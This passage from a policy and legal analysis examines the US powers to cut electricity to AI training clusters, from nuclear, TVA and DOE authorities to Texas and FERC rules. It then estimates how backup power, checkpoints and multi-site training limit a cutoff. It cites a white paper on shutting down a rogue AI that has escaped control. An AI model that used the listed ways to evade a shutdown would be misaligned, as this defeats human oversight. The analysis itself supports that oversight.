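Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act applies when Congress declares war or a national emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, can then suspend any license if it judges this necessary for "the common defense and security". It can also order a licensed plant to operate, send people in to run it, and take back nuclear fuel. The government has to pay for damage caused by running a plant or taking its fuel.

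A presidential declaration is not enough to trigger section 108, although it may unlock many other emergency powers (Kranz cites a Brennan Center count of 150 statutory provisions). Congress has not declared war since 1942, twelve years before it passed the Act, and the NRC is not known to have used the power.

Suspending a reactor's license would also do little to stop most data centers. When an AI company contracts for nuclear power, the reactor usually feeds the grid and the data center draws from the grid. If the reactor shut down, the data center would keep running on power from other plants, and supplies would tighten for everyone in the region. Only a site wired directly to a reactor would lose its supply, and none of the four largest clusters is known to be wired that way. Amazon's data center beside the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania began with a direct connection, but in 2025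 Amazon and the plant's owner agreed to switch to delivery over the grid.

The NRC can also shut down an unsafe reactor without a declaration by Congress, but only for a problem with the reactor, not with a customer. If Congress were alarmed enough about an AI system to declare a national emergency, it could authorize the government to shut down the data center directly.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

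TVA sells electricity wholesale to Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city-owned utility that supplies Colossus 2. TVA staff could open breakers on the agency's own transmission lines without asking a private utility to cooperate.

TVA's board would be responsible for that decision. The president appoints its members with the Senate's consent. No statute lets the president order TVA to disconnect a particular customer, but the president can put considerable pressure on the board. In 2025 President Trump removed three directors, which left the board without a quorum for months. Directors who refused a request to cut off a data center would know they could lose their jobs.

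The board would still need a legal reason. The TVA Act states that TVA's power projects are mainly to benefit the region's people, particularly households and farms, and that selling to industry is a secondary purpose. TVA could rely on this provision to put Memphis households ahead of Colossus 2 in a shortage. The provision gives much weaker support for cutting off a customer because of what its computers are doing.

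TVA also has to honor its contract with the Memphis utility, which has its own obligations to the data center. If TVA cut the supply for a reason its contract did not allow, it could be sued. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), the Supreme Court held that people can generally sue TVA over its commercial activities, such as selling electricity, as they could sue a private company.

Section 20 of the TVA Act is more explicit about breaking contracts. In a war or national emergency declared by Congress, the government can take possession of TVA's property for war purposes, but it must compensate customers whose power contracts it violates in doing so. Congress therefore expected in 1933 that the government might divert TVA's electricity from paying customers. As with section 108, the government cannot use this authority until Congress acts.

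Colossus 2 would still have its own gas plant under any of these routes, so a TVA cutoff would probably shrink a training run there instead of ending it.

### The Bonneville Power Administration

The Secretary of Energy has a closer relationship with Bonneville than with TVA because Bonneville's administrator works under the Secretary. If the Secretary wanted a data center in the Pacific Northwest disconnected from one of Bonneville's lines, federal employees could do it, but they would need a justification in Bonneville's statutes or contracts, such as a threat to the safe operation of the grid.

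Bonneville sells most of its power wholesale to public utilities. Under the Northwest Power Act of 1980, a new site, such as a data center, that adds an average of 10 MW or more within a year counts as a "new large single load", and the utility has to pay a higher rate for any Bonneville power it supplies to that site. A data center may therefore buy its electricity from someone else and depend on Bonneville only for delivery.

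None of the four largest clusters is in Bonneville's area, but its control over transmission could matter more if AI companies built larger training sites there.

### Data centers on DOE land

In July 2025, DOE chose four of its sites for AI data centers and new power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah site in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Private companies would build and run the data centers, with DOE as their landlord.

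A DOE lease can include a trigger written specifically for AI, which none of the emergency statutes has. The tenant could agree to stop a training run if the Secretary found that a model posed a serious danger, to let inspectors in, and to shut down its own generators as well as its grid connection. One of the statutes DOE uses to lease surplus property lets the Secretary set terms that promote national security or the public interest, so DOE should have the authority to include such a clause.

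Getting a company to agree would be difficult. A developer borrowing billions of dollars has to persuade lenders that the site will produce income for many years, and a clause letting DOE turn off the power would make the project riskier. DOE would have to define the danger fairly narrowly or offer the company something in return, such as cheap land or faster permits. It would also have to get the clause into the lease before signing, since a landlord cannot add conditions later without the tenant's consent. The government has a stronger default position on military land, where Congress requires leases to let the government revoke them at any time unless the government decides that omitting this condition would serve national defense or the public interest.

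If DOE shut down a tenant whose contract had no suitable clause, the tenant could sue for breach. The government is often not liable when a general law prevents it from keeping a promise, but an order against one tenant is not a general law. As with a Fifth Amendment claim, winning would generally bring the tenant money without restoring its power, so DOE might be able to keep a cluster offline during a crisis and compensate the tenant afterward.

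### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Who can be ordered | How long | Past use | Could it stop a cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215A, Federal Power Act | Attack on the grid or geomagnetic storm, actual or imminent | President, then Energy Secretary | NERC, its regional bodies, and owners, users and operators of critical grid infrastructure | 15 days, renewable | None known | Probably, if an AI system at a grid-connected site is attacking the grid |
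| Title III, Natural Gas Policy Act | Severe gas shortage | President | Companies that supply, transport or use gas | 120 days, renewable | None known, but Carter used a 1977 version | Only a site that depends on gas, during a shortage |
| Section 404, Fuel Use Act | Severe energy supply interruption | President | Power plants and large fuel-burning installations | Up to 90 days, can be extended | No known ban on gas or oil | Only a site that makes its own power, during a fuel emergency |
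| Section 108, Atomic Energy Act | War or national emergency declared by Congress | NRC | Holders of nuclear licenses | While the war or emergency lasts | None known | Only a site wired directly to a reactor |
| TVA as supplier | Shortage or contract terms; seizure needs a declaration by Congress | TVA board; the government for a seizure | TVA's staff and the Memphis utility | Depends on the contract or emergency | No known cutoff of an AI cluster | Only its grid supply |
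| Bonneville as supplier | Grid conditions or contract terms | Administrator, under the Energy Secretary | Bonneville's staff and customers | Depends on the conditions or contract | No known cutoff of an AI cluster | Only its grid supply |
| DOE as landlord | Whatever the lease specifies | Energy Secretary | The tenant | Whatever the lease specifies | No known case | Yes, including on-site power, if the lease allows it |

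## When can states, grid operators and utilities disconnect a data center?

Utilities disconnect customers every day without a federal emergency, mostly over unpaid bills, and grid operators can have whole neighborhoods cut off when supply runs short. These powers apply to any data center on the grid, but nearly all depend on the customer's bill or equipment or the condition of the grid, so they are of little use against a training run that is dangerous for some other reason. The main exceptions are court orders and governors' general emergency powers. A state could create another exception by attaching conditions to new connections.

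### The duty to serve

A monopoly utility generally has to serve anyone in its territory who applies and can pay, on reasonable terms and without unfair discrimination. The duty comes from common law, and states have since written versions of it into statute. A utility therefore cannot turn away an AI company just because the utility's managers think the company's research is reckless.

The detailed terms are in the utility's tariff, the schedule of rates and conditions that the state commission approves, and often in a separate contract for the largest customers. Indiana Michigan Power, which supplies New Carlisle, has tariff terms for new customers that need at least 70 MW at one site. Indiana's commission approved them in February 2025, after a settlement that Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined. A customer commits for at least 12 years and pays each month for at least 80 percent of the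 capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less. These terms protect other customers from paying for lines and power plants that a departing data center no longer needs, and they apply regardless of what the computers are doing.

Indiana's general rules on disconnection are more relevant. A utility can disconnect a customer without notice if a condition endangers life, physical safety or property. It can also do so on the order of a court, the commission or another authorized public authority, or if it finds fraud or tampering with its equipment.

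A judge would probably take the first ground to mean hazards such as damaged wiring, because it appears alongside meter tampering in rules about electrical service, though read literally it could also cover a dangerous AI model. A utility that relied on it to stop a training run would risk a very large claim for damages if it was wrong about either the law or the model.

With a court order, the utility would not have to make that guess. A state attorney general could sue the AI company, argue that its training run is a public nuisance, and ask a judge to halt it. If the company disobeyed, the judge could order the utility to disconnect the site. An order against the company would also cover the company's own turbines and diesel engines, which a utility cannot control. But the attorney general would need strong evidence of danger, and nobody is known to have brought such a case over a training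 run.

Some large customers choose interruptible service, which costs less because the utility may cut their supply under agreed conditions. The contract typically sets how much notice the utility must give and how many hours a year it can interrupt service. A utility that interrupted service to stop a dangerous model would breach the contract unless the contract listed that as a reason. An AI company could agree to such a clause, but utilities have little incentive to ask for one.

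### Customers cut off for what they do

Courts have considered whether a utility may cut off customers because of how they use its service, mostly in cases about telephones and bookmakers. In *People v. Brophy* (1942), a California appeals court wrote that a telephone company could not refuse service just because it believed the customer's information would help others break the law. The state's supreme court went further in *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), striking down a rule that made telephone companies disconnect suspected bookmakers on the word of the police. The court required police to convince a magistrate first. A 1961 federal law requires telephone companies to cut off gambling lines when law enforcement notifies them.

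Under this approach, a utility should not police its customers on its own initiative, but legislators can require it to cut them off if the procedure is fair. Legislators could presumably likewise require electric utilities to cut off data centers that carry out unlawful training runs, but they would first have to make some training runs unlawful.

In August 2020, Los Angeles Mayor Eric Garcetti authorized the city's utility to shut off power and water at houses that repeatedly held large parties during the pandemic. The city did this at a house in the Hollywood Hills later that month. The parties violated an existing health order, and the city owned the utility. Most officials would have neither advantage in an AI emergency.

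Utilities can also treat one type of computing differently when it affects their costs. The public utility district in Grant County, Washington, put cryptocurrency miners in a separate class with higher rates, partly because the miners might leave suddenly. Federal courts rejected the miners' challenge in *Blocktree Properties v. Public Utility District No. 2 of Grant County*. A utility could probably defend a separate class for AI data centers in the same way. A rule aimed at one model would be much harder to defend, because a dangerous model does not cost the utility more to serve than a safe one.

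### How operators choose whom to shed

When ERCOT has to shed load, it divides the total among the utilities roughly in proportion to their share of peak demand, and each utility uses its own plan to choose which circuits to disconnect.

Rolling blackouts usually rotate among neighborhood circuits, so they can miss a data center on its own line. Texas had a similar problem during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. Millions of households lost power and at least 246 people died, while some industrial sites kept power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

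A utility would have good reasons to put a large AI cluster near the top of its list of customers to disconnect. Disconnecting a 1,000 MW site frees about as much power as cutting off 200,000 Texas homes at peak demand, and the site probably has backup generation. Choosing the cluster because of the model it was training would be harder to defend, since utilities may not discriminate unfairly among customers. But that motive would be hard to prove in a real shortage, because the cluster's size alone could explain the choice. Whatever the motive, the utility would have to reconnect the site when the shortage ended.

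### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has one of the most detailed state laws on disconnecting data centers, Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 20, 2025. Its interconnection standards cover new or expanded connections in ERCOT's region that bring a single site's demand above 75 MW. The Public Utility Commission of Texas can lower that threshold.

The law creates several separate ways to reduce a data center's demand, which apply to different sites.

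| Measure | Which sites | When ERCOT can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory load shedding | Non-critical customers connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025 | When it is shedding firm load |
| Backup generation or curtailment of the customer's load | Sites above 75 MW under the new standards whose backup can carry at least half their demand | Before or during an energy emergency, after it has used nearly all the services it can buy |
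| Conditions on sites beside existing power plants | New sites of 75 MW or more that share a connection with a plant registered by September 1, 2025 | During an actual or anticipated emergency |
| Paid reductions | Sites of 75 MW or more that volunteer | In an anticipated emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |

Mandatory load shedding is the broadest measure. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that it covers all non-critical customers connected at transmission voltage after the cutoff date. The 75 MW threshold does not apply. Under a committee version of the Texas Legislature's bill, utilities must have a procedure and any necessary equipment ready before they connect the customer, and should coordinate with the customer where feasible. Critical natural gas facilities are exempt, as are industrial customers where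 losing power would endanger people on the premises. An AI data center would be unlikely to qualify for either exemption.

The law's cutoff date may exempt at least part of the largest Texas cluster, OpenAI's Abilene site, from this requirement because the site began operating in 2025. Its utility can still disconnect it in an ordinary shortage. The requirement does not apply to islanded sites such as Stargate Frontier.

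The second measure resembles DOE's backup-generation orders. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025), ERCOT can require facilities to either run backup generators or curtail load, but only after it has deployed all available market services except those that stabilize the grid's frequency. In the committee version, the Texas Legislature specified that this power did not authorize anyone to break emission limits. A federal order can waive those limits, so ERCOT may still need DOE's help with diesel generators.

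The Commission has implemented the law in stages, adopting the main interconnection standards on September 18, 2026. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the Commission had dropped a nonrefundable fee from its March draft and given developers longer to start drawing power. Senate Bill 6 requires the standards to include the choice between backup and curtailment, so the Commission could not have removed that choice entirely.

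### The Goodnight wind farm case

The Commission has been strict with data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes a July 24, 2026 order about a 260 MW AI data center that the developer Crusoe was planning with Google in Armstrong County. It would share a grid connection with the 265.5 MW Goodnight wind farm and another Crusoe data center of 265 MW.

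ERCOT wanted to be able to disconnect both data centers, with a combined demand of 525.5 MW, in an emergency. The companies objected that this counted the wind farm twice. They argued that the law let ERCOT recover only the generation that the grid would lose, which was at most the wind farm's output. ERCOT replied that companies could then pair very large data centers with small generators, and it would be unable to disconnect most of the demand.

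The Commission sided with ERCOT, reasoning that if only the first data center shut down, the second could use the wind farm's output and none of it would reach the grid. The new data center must therefore disconnect fully within 30 minutes of an instruction, without compensation. ERCOT must give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. The companies must ask the Commission to review the conditions three to five years after the order.

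Crusoe also argued that such fast shutdowns could damage hardware and destroy data. The Commission treated this as a business risk that the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. Its response is a useful precedent for regulators because other AI companies are likely to raise the same objection. But the Commission can impose these conditions only as needed for grid reliability, so it could not use them to halt a training run when grid reliability was not at risk.

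The same limit applies to every measure in the table. Even so, Senate Bill 6 could make it easier to carry out a cutoff ordered under another law. A utility that has installed equipment to disconnect one data center without blacking out its neighbors can use that equipment to follow an order from a court or a governor.

### Disconnecting a site that endangers the grid

In July 2026, the Commission also approved rules for large computing sites that disconnect from the grid during brief voltage disturbances. A site that fails to stay connected normally gets time to investigate and fix the problem. But according to the consultancy Kenteel Engineering, quoted by Utility Dive, ERCOT can order a site off the grid if its operation poses an imminent risk to reliability. The site then stays off until it convinces ERCOT that it complies with the rules.

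This power does not require a shortage and has no fixed time limit, so it could keep a cluster off the grid for longer than load shedding would. It also comes closest to depending on what a cluster computes, because ERCOT might be able to disconnect a cluster if the swings in demand from a large training run endangered the grid. But the company could reduce the swings with batteries or by smoothing the workload, and ERCOT would then have to reconnect the cluster, however dangerous the model was.

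Companies dispute whether ERCOT has this authority. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that the legislature deliberately left retail customers out of ERCOT's jurisdiction. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers said that its members, unlike companies that trade in the wholesale market, had never agreed to ERCOT's rules. A lawyer on the Commission's staff replied that ERCOT did not need explicit statutory authority, because the Commission could delegate its own. The industry's argument seems stronger for a factory that only buys power than for a data center that signs a new connection agreement accepting the rules.

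### Connecting sooner in return for interruptions

Grid operators are also offering to connect large customers before all the necessary power plants and lines exist, if the customers accept interruptions until they are built. The Southwest Power Pool's version is called Conditional High Impact Large Load Service. In January 2026, PJM's board proposed a "connect and manage" approach, under which PJM could act before an emergency to curtail new large loads that had not brought their own generation.

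Texas considered something similar. The committee version of Senate Bill 6 would have given priority to sites that agreed, for at least ten years, to cut their load or switch to backup whenever ERCOT told them to, and would have fined those that then failed to do so. ERCOT's current process, Batch Zero, studies large connection requests as a group. According to White & Case, one option lets a site with its own generation accept a firm cap on what it draws from the grid. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT expects to publish the transmission plan for this first batch in the fall of 2027.

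These arrangements appeal to AI companies because a year's delay can cost far more than a few days of interruptions. They also give the grid operator a contractual right to interrupt the site, which avoids many arguments about statutory authority. But the agreed reasons for interruption are shortages and overloaded lines. The arrangements also encourage companies to build enough of their own generation to keep running during an interruption, which would make a grid cutoff less effective at stopping a training run.

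### FERC's orders to six grid operators

FERC may soon require operators to offer more arrangements of this kind. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the commission to consider standard federal rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. On June 18, 2026, FERC responded by ordering each of the six regional operators it regulates to defend its existing tariff or propose changes. The six are PJM, MISO, the Southwest Power Pool, and the operators in California, New England and New York.

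The orders cover five subjects:

- how operators study requests to serve large loads
- who pays for grid upgrades
- data centers that share a site with a power plant
- service for customers willing to limit their use
- power plants built to serve large loads nearby

Each operator also had to report within 30 days on how it would secure enough generation. Forecasters expect peak demand in PJM to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that growth.

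In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff does not require equipment that would let PJM remotely disconnect large loads when needed for reliability. It suggested that the tariff specify when PJM could do this, such as in an emergency, and require the customer to pay for the equipment. It also wanted the terms written into service agreements so that PJM could enforce them. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new site of at least 50 MW connected at more than 69,000 volts, excluding sites that share a connection with a power plant.

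This would be a major change. PJM now asks transmission owners for help, and utility staff telephone the data centers. Under the new arrangement, one control room could directly disconnect many AI sites, so an order to disconnect a cluster, from any authority with the power to issue one, would depend less on the cooperation of local utilities.

No such switch is required yet. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders do not themselves change any tariff. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) gives August 17 as the deadline for replies and September 16 for comments on them, but operators could ask FERC to pause the process for up to 90 days while they prepared proposals. FERC wants the reforms to apply to future service with minimal disruption to existing agreements, so clusters already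 running may keep their current terms.

### Where federal authority stops

The orders also leave open how much FERC can regulate matters traditionally left to the states. Wright's proposal alarmed state regulators, who normally oversee utilities' service to data centers. FERC took a narrower approach, claiming exclusive authority over interstate transmission service for large loads, including the studies that decide which upgrades are needed. It accepted that states still regulate the terms of retail sales, decide who may sell to retail customers, and control where data centers are built.

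FERC's approach relies on a distinction between the data center and the company that takes transmission service on its behalf, usually its utility. FERC regulates the transmission service, and the state regulates the utility's sale to the data center. The distinction works reasonably well for studies and upgrade costs, but it is less convincing for remote disconnection, where the transmission operator would switch off the data center itself, which is a retail customer.

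A state could argue that the right to disconnect a retail customer is a term of retail service. FERC could answer that PJM was only limiting the use of its transmission lines. It could also cite *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), in which the Supreme Court upheld federal rules for demand response even though they affected retail customers' behavior. FERC would probably win if PJM could disconnect customers only in response to real threats to the transmission system, but a broader right to disconnect would be more vulnerable to challenge.

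Courts have little to review for now. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) reported that, according to analysts, FERC's decision to question operators' tariffs instead of imposing a rule shields it from litigation over its authority. The dispute will probably return when FERC approves or imposes specific terms.

FERC could not easily approve a tariff that let PJM disconnect a data center because its model was dangerous. FERC's job is to keep transmission rates and practices reasonable and prevent undue discrimination. Two 1,000 MW sites with the same electrical behavior put the same burden on the grid, even if only one is training a dangerous model.

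### Conditions that have nothing to do with the grid

States have more freedom when a data center is not yet connected to the grid. On August 3, 2026, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the Texas grid. Pending requests of all types had reached about 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand. Companies had to disclose their electricity use, water use, public subsidies, owners, and plans for dealing with local communities. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects that withheld this information could be denied access to the grid.

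Law firms disagree about how much the order changed. White & Case considers it a request for information that imposes no new burdens, while Pillsbury advises developers to treat the audit as a requirement they must meet before they can connect. Pillsbury's advice seems more realistic, because ERCOT postponed its next round of decisions the same day. On August 20 the Commission let ERCOT continue under a modified schedule, with 250 to 300 projects to review.

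Abbott's order covers ownership and water use, which have little to do with whether the grid can carry a site's load. A future governor could also ask which companies will train models at a site and what safety testing they do. Refusing a connection because of the answers would need a firmer legal basis, preferably a statute. New York's legislature provided a partial model in 2022, when it imposed a two-year pause on new air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power certain cryptocurrency mining. That law restricted on-site power because of the type of computing it supported.

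An AI company could challenge a similar law by arguing that it burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with federal policy. Even if the law survived, it would affect clusters still being planned and leave existing ones running.

### Governors' emergency powers

Governors have broader powers in an emergency, some of which do not depend on an electricity shortage. The California Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim an emergency when conditions threaten "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property". Its examples include a sudden and severe energy shortage, epidemics and cyberterrorism. The governor can then exercise the state's full police power in the affected area, issue orders with the force of law, and commandeer private property in return for reasonable payment.

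Governor Gray Davis used the Act during California's electricity crisis in early 2001. He ordered shops to reduce their outdoor lighting after closing time and threatened fines of up to $1,000. The order restricted how customers used electricity but did not ask utilities to disconnect them. Davis also commandeered contracts that entitled two large utilities to buy power at well below market prices. Duke Energy, one of the suppliers, sued, and in *Duke Energy Trading and Marketing v. Davis* (2001) a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Power Act overrode the seizures.

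The ruling protects wholesale contracts, but a governor who ordered a utility to stop serving one data center would have a stronger legal position, because retail service is mainly a state matter. If there were credible evidence that a model was about to cause mass casualties, a California governor could probably order a cutoff and defend it in court, at least for a short time. The governor could also order the company itself to stop, which would cover its on-site generation.

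None of the four largest clusters is in California, but Texas has a comparable law. The Texas Disaster Act covers an imminent threat of severe harm from "any natural or man-made cause" and lets the governor commandeer private property, with compensation. It could therefore apply to Abilene and to Stargate Frontier, which a utility or ERCOT couldn't disconnect because it isn't connected to the grid. The governor would probably need outside help to judge how dangerous an AI model was. The company could sue immediately, and federal officials might support it if they disagreed with the governor about the danger or wanted the model for national defense. No governor is known to have used emergency powers to shut down an AI data center.

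## What would cutting the power do to a training run and to the grid?

If a utility disconnected a 1,000 MW training site, the run would stop immediately unless the chips had backup power. With enough diesel generators for its whole load, the site could continue the run for about a day on the fuel in its tanks, and longer if trucks delivered more. A complete stop would probably erase less than an hour of training, because AI companies save copies of a model as they train it. The cutoff would mainly delay the run until the power returned or the company found other chips.

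Suddenly losing 1,000 MW of demand also disturbs the grid. Operators have coped with larger losses, and they can avoid most of the risk by reducing the site's supply gradually.

### A 1,000 MW site, minute by minute

AI companies generally don't publish how their training clusters would behave if they lost grid power, so this example relies on assumptions. These assumptions are plausible for a large data center with full backup power, but real sites vary.

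- The site draws 1,000 MW, about 770 MW of it for computing hardware and the rest for cooling and other overhead.
- Batteries can carry the whole load, including the cooling pumps, for five minutes.
- About 350 diesel generators of 3 MW each can take over the whole load within a minute.
- The tanks hold enough fuel for 24 hours, and the generators burn 70 gallons per megawatt-hour.
- A tanker truck carries 9,000 gallons.

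| Time after the cutoff | What happens at the site |
|---|---|
| Under a second | The draw from the grid falls from 1,000 MW to zero. Batteries take over and training continues. |
| 10 to 60 seconds | The diesel engines start and pick up the load in blocks. |
| 1 to 5 minutes | The batteries start recharging. If many engines have failed to start, staff have a few minutes to save the model and shut down some of the chips. |
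| 1 hour | The engines have burned 70,000 gallons. |
| 12 hours | Half the fuel is gone. The company has to decide whether it can count on enough deliveries to keep running at full load. |
| 23 hours | If no fuel has come, staff save the model and shut down the racks in stages, with coolant flowing until the hardware has cooled. |
| 24 hours | The tanks are empty. |

The effects of a power cut are least speculative for the first few minutes. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line, data centers in Virginia moved about 1,500 MW to backup power. NERC's *Incident Review* puts the amount that stayed off the grid for hours at about 1,260 MW. Many separate data centers shared this load, so it is imperfect evidence about one enormous site, but backup systems have evidently carried more than a gigawatt in total.

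Cooling could fail before the chips lose power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a design in which each rack of chips draws about 140 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hundred homes. With that much power in each rack, the chips would overheat quickly if the coolant stopped, so the pumps need batteries too.

After the first day, fuel is the main constraint. At full load the site would burn 1.68 million gallons of diesel a day (1,000 MW × 24 hours × 70 gallons), around 1 percent of what the country uses. That is 187 truckloads a day, or one every eight minutes. A company that could arrange only 50 truckloads a day could run about 270 MW, a little over a quarter of the site. Running the generators for weeks could also exceed the hours the site's air permit allows.

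The company would have a strong financial reason to try running on diesel, because leaving the chips idle would cost more. At $4 a gallon, a day's diesel would cost $6.7 million. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the cost of Microsoft's Atlanta site at $12.2 billion for 321 MW of IT power. At the same cost per megawatt, this site would cost about $29 billion, or $16 million a day over five years.

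Full backup also gives the company one more day of training even if no fuel trucks arrive, so it could complete a run that was within a day of finishing.

### Work lost between checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model and the other data needed to resume training. Companies save checkpoints often because large clusters break down frequently. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training job on about 16,000 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days, roughly once every three hours. The job still spent more than 90 percent of that time on useful training.

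If a company saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a sudden stop erases 15 minutes of work on average and 30 minutes at most. Fifteen minutes is about 0.01 percent of a 90-day training run and, at $16 million a day, costs about $170,000. With a checkpoint every three hours, the average loss rises to 90 minutes, which is less than 0.1 percent of the run.

Batteries could reduce the loss of training progress to almost nothing by powering the cluster while it saves a checkpoint. For a model with two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 28 terabytes in total. The storage system Meta built for Llama 3 could take in 2 terabytes a second, so it could save this checkpoint in about 14 seconds.

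A power cutoff would delay a training run by the length of the cutoff, plus the time to restart and the time to redo lost work. Restarting could take hours to days, because some hardware usually fails when a large site loses power and starts up again. In the Goodnight wind farm case, Crusoe told Texas regulators that fast shutdowns could damage hardware and destroy data. For a training run, the hardware damage is the more serious concern.

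### Sites with less backup, or with their own power plant

The table shows how much training a 1,000 MW site would lose in a one-week cutoff. It assumes that training speed is proportional to power, that each set of diesel tanks holds one day's fuel, and that gas plants can run without the grid. It leaves out restart time.

| Supply at the site | First day | Next six days | Training lost |
|---|---|---|---|
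| No backup for the chips | Stopped | Stopped | 7 days |
| Diesel for 300 MW, no deliveries | 30% speed | Stopped | 6.7 days |
| Diesel for 1,000 MW, no deliveries | Full speed | Stopped | 6 days |
| Diesel for 1,000 MW, 187 truckloads a day | Full speed | Full speed | None |
| 400 MW of gas turbines, no diesel | 40% speed | 40% speed | 4.2 days |
| 1,200 MW gas plant | Full speed | Full speed | None |
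| Islanded site | No grid supply to cut | No grid supply to cut | None |

At a site with partial backup, the first few minutes are the hardest. If the site loses 1,000 MW of grid power and has 300 MW of generators, it must shut down 700 MW of equipment before the batteries run out, or the generators will overload and stop too. Training would probably have to stop and restart from a checkpoint on fewer chips.

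Gas turbines have a large advantage over diesel engines because a pipeline can supply them indefinitely. Over a week without diesel deliveries, even a gas plant that covers 40 percent of the load would outperform full diesel backup. To stop such a site, the government would have to use its powers over fuel or order the company to stop.

Some new training sites are more exposed to a cutoff than ordinary data centers. For its Fairwater site near Atlanta, Microsoft chose a location with a very reliable grid supply and left out on-site generation and uninterruptible power supplies for the AI chips, which saved money and construction time. The site has some energy storage, but Microsoft describes it as a way to smooth swings in demand. If the utility cut the power, the chips would probably stop within seconds or minutes.

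Companies can save money by building training sites without backup power, because checkpoints let a training run resume after a short outage with little lost progress. A bank or hospital that rents computing power cannot tolerate such an outage. The trend toward training sites without backup makes cutoffs more effective, but the trend toward on-site gas generation makes them less effective, and it is hard to tell which will matter more.

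### What a cutoff leaves intact

A power cut does not delete the model, because checkpoints are stored on disks or solid-state drives, which keep their data without electricity. A careful company also keeps copies at another site. The two-trillion-parameter model would take up about 4 terabytes without the extra data needed to resume training. A 400-gigabit-per-second connection could send that to another data center in 80 seconds, well before the batteries ran out.

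Running the model takes far less power than training it. Microsoft says each of its racks has more than 14 terabytes of pooled memory, so one rack could hold the whole model. A company, or a thief with a copy, could therefore run the partly trained model on about one seven-thousandth of the training site's power. Cutting power to the site would stop training there, but it would not stop anyone from using a model that was already dangerous.

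Cutting the power would not necessarily end the training run either. The company could move the latest checkpoint to another cluster, if it had one available, and many companies now train across several sites. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that large training jobs were quickly outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* states that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". Microsoft built a dedicated fiber network to connect its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia with its older AI supercomputers.

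If a company divided a training run equally among three sites and one lost power, the whole run might stop briefly while the software reconfigured itself for the other two. It could then continue at about two-thirds speed. To stop the run completely, the government would have to cut power to all three sites, which might have different utilities, grid operators and state regulators.

These are a company's descriptions of its own product, and they do not show how much of any particular run happens at each site. Distance still matters because the chips doing the most tightly coordinated work need to be close together, and Microsoft itself calls the speed of light a key bottleneck. Other parts of training, such as generating practice data, are easier to spread out. Cutting power to the right site could therefore slow a run by more than that site's share of the chips, but to identify that site,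 officials would need to know how the company had divided the work.

Finished models are even harder to stop by cutting power, because companies serve them from many data centers. A cutoff at the training site would leave them running. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper about an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) list five ways a power shutdown could fail, one of which is that the system may be hard to physically locate. They expect demand for a shutdown to be strongest when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware. A training cluster is much easier to identify than the hardware running a system that has spread to other computers.

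### The loss of 1,500 MW in July 2024

When a large customer suddenly disconnects, power plants briefly generate more than the grid needs. Frequency rises, and automatic controls reduce the generators' output. Voltage rises too, because the lines are carrying less power. According to POWER Magazine, generators already at their minimum output cannot reduce it further, and operators start switching off capacitor banks, devices that raise voltage.

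The Virginia disturbance started at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, when a surge protector failed on a 230,000-volt line. The line's controls automatically tried to restore service several times, as they should after a temporary fault, but each attempt caused another short circuit. The line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. The longest short circuit lasted only 66 thousandths of a second, but they cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

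The data centers disconnected themselves, and the utilities' equipment worked properly. Many of the data centers had controls that count voltage dips and switch the site to backup power, typically after three dips within a minute. Staff then have to reconnect the site to the grid by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip.

Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second and settled after about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off capacitor banks to bring it down. NERC concluded that neither had reached a dangerous level, but warned that the risk would grow along with data centers. Grid planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, not of this much demand.

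Disconnecting a single 1,000 MW site would remove two-thirds as much load. On the same grid and in similar conditions, frequency would rise by about 0.03 cycles a second. Texas has a smaller grid, so the same loss would raise its frequency more. The advantages of a deliberate cutoff are that no short circuit comes first and that operators can choose the time and prepare for it.

The larger event, on July 22, 2026, shows how one loss of load can lead to another. According to PJM, data centers disconnected 2,970 MW of load after a line failed in Northern Virginia. That raised the voltage enough to make a second group disconnect another 1,099 MW. PJM's total load fell by about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the two combined, perhaps because other demand was rising or some load had already returned. PJM brought generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that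 NERC's standards allow.

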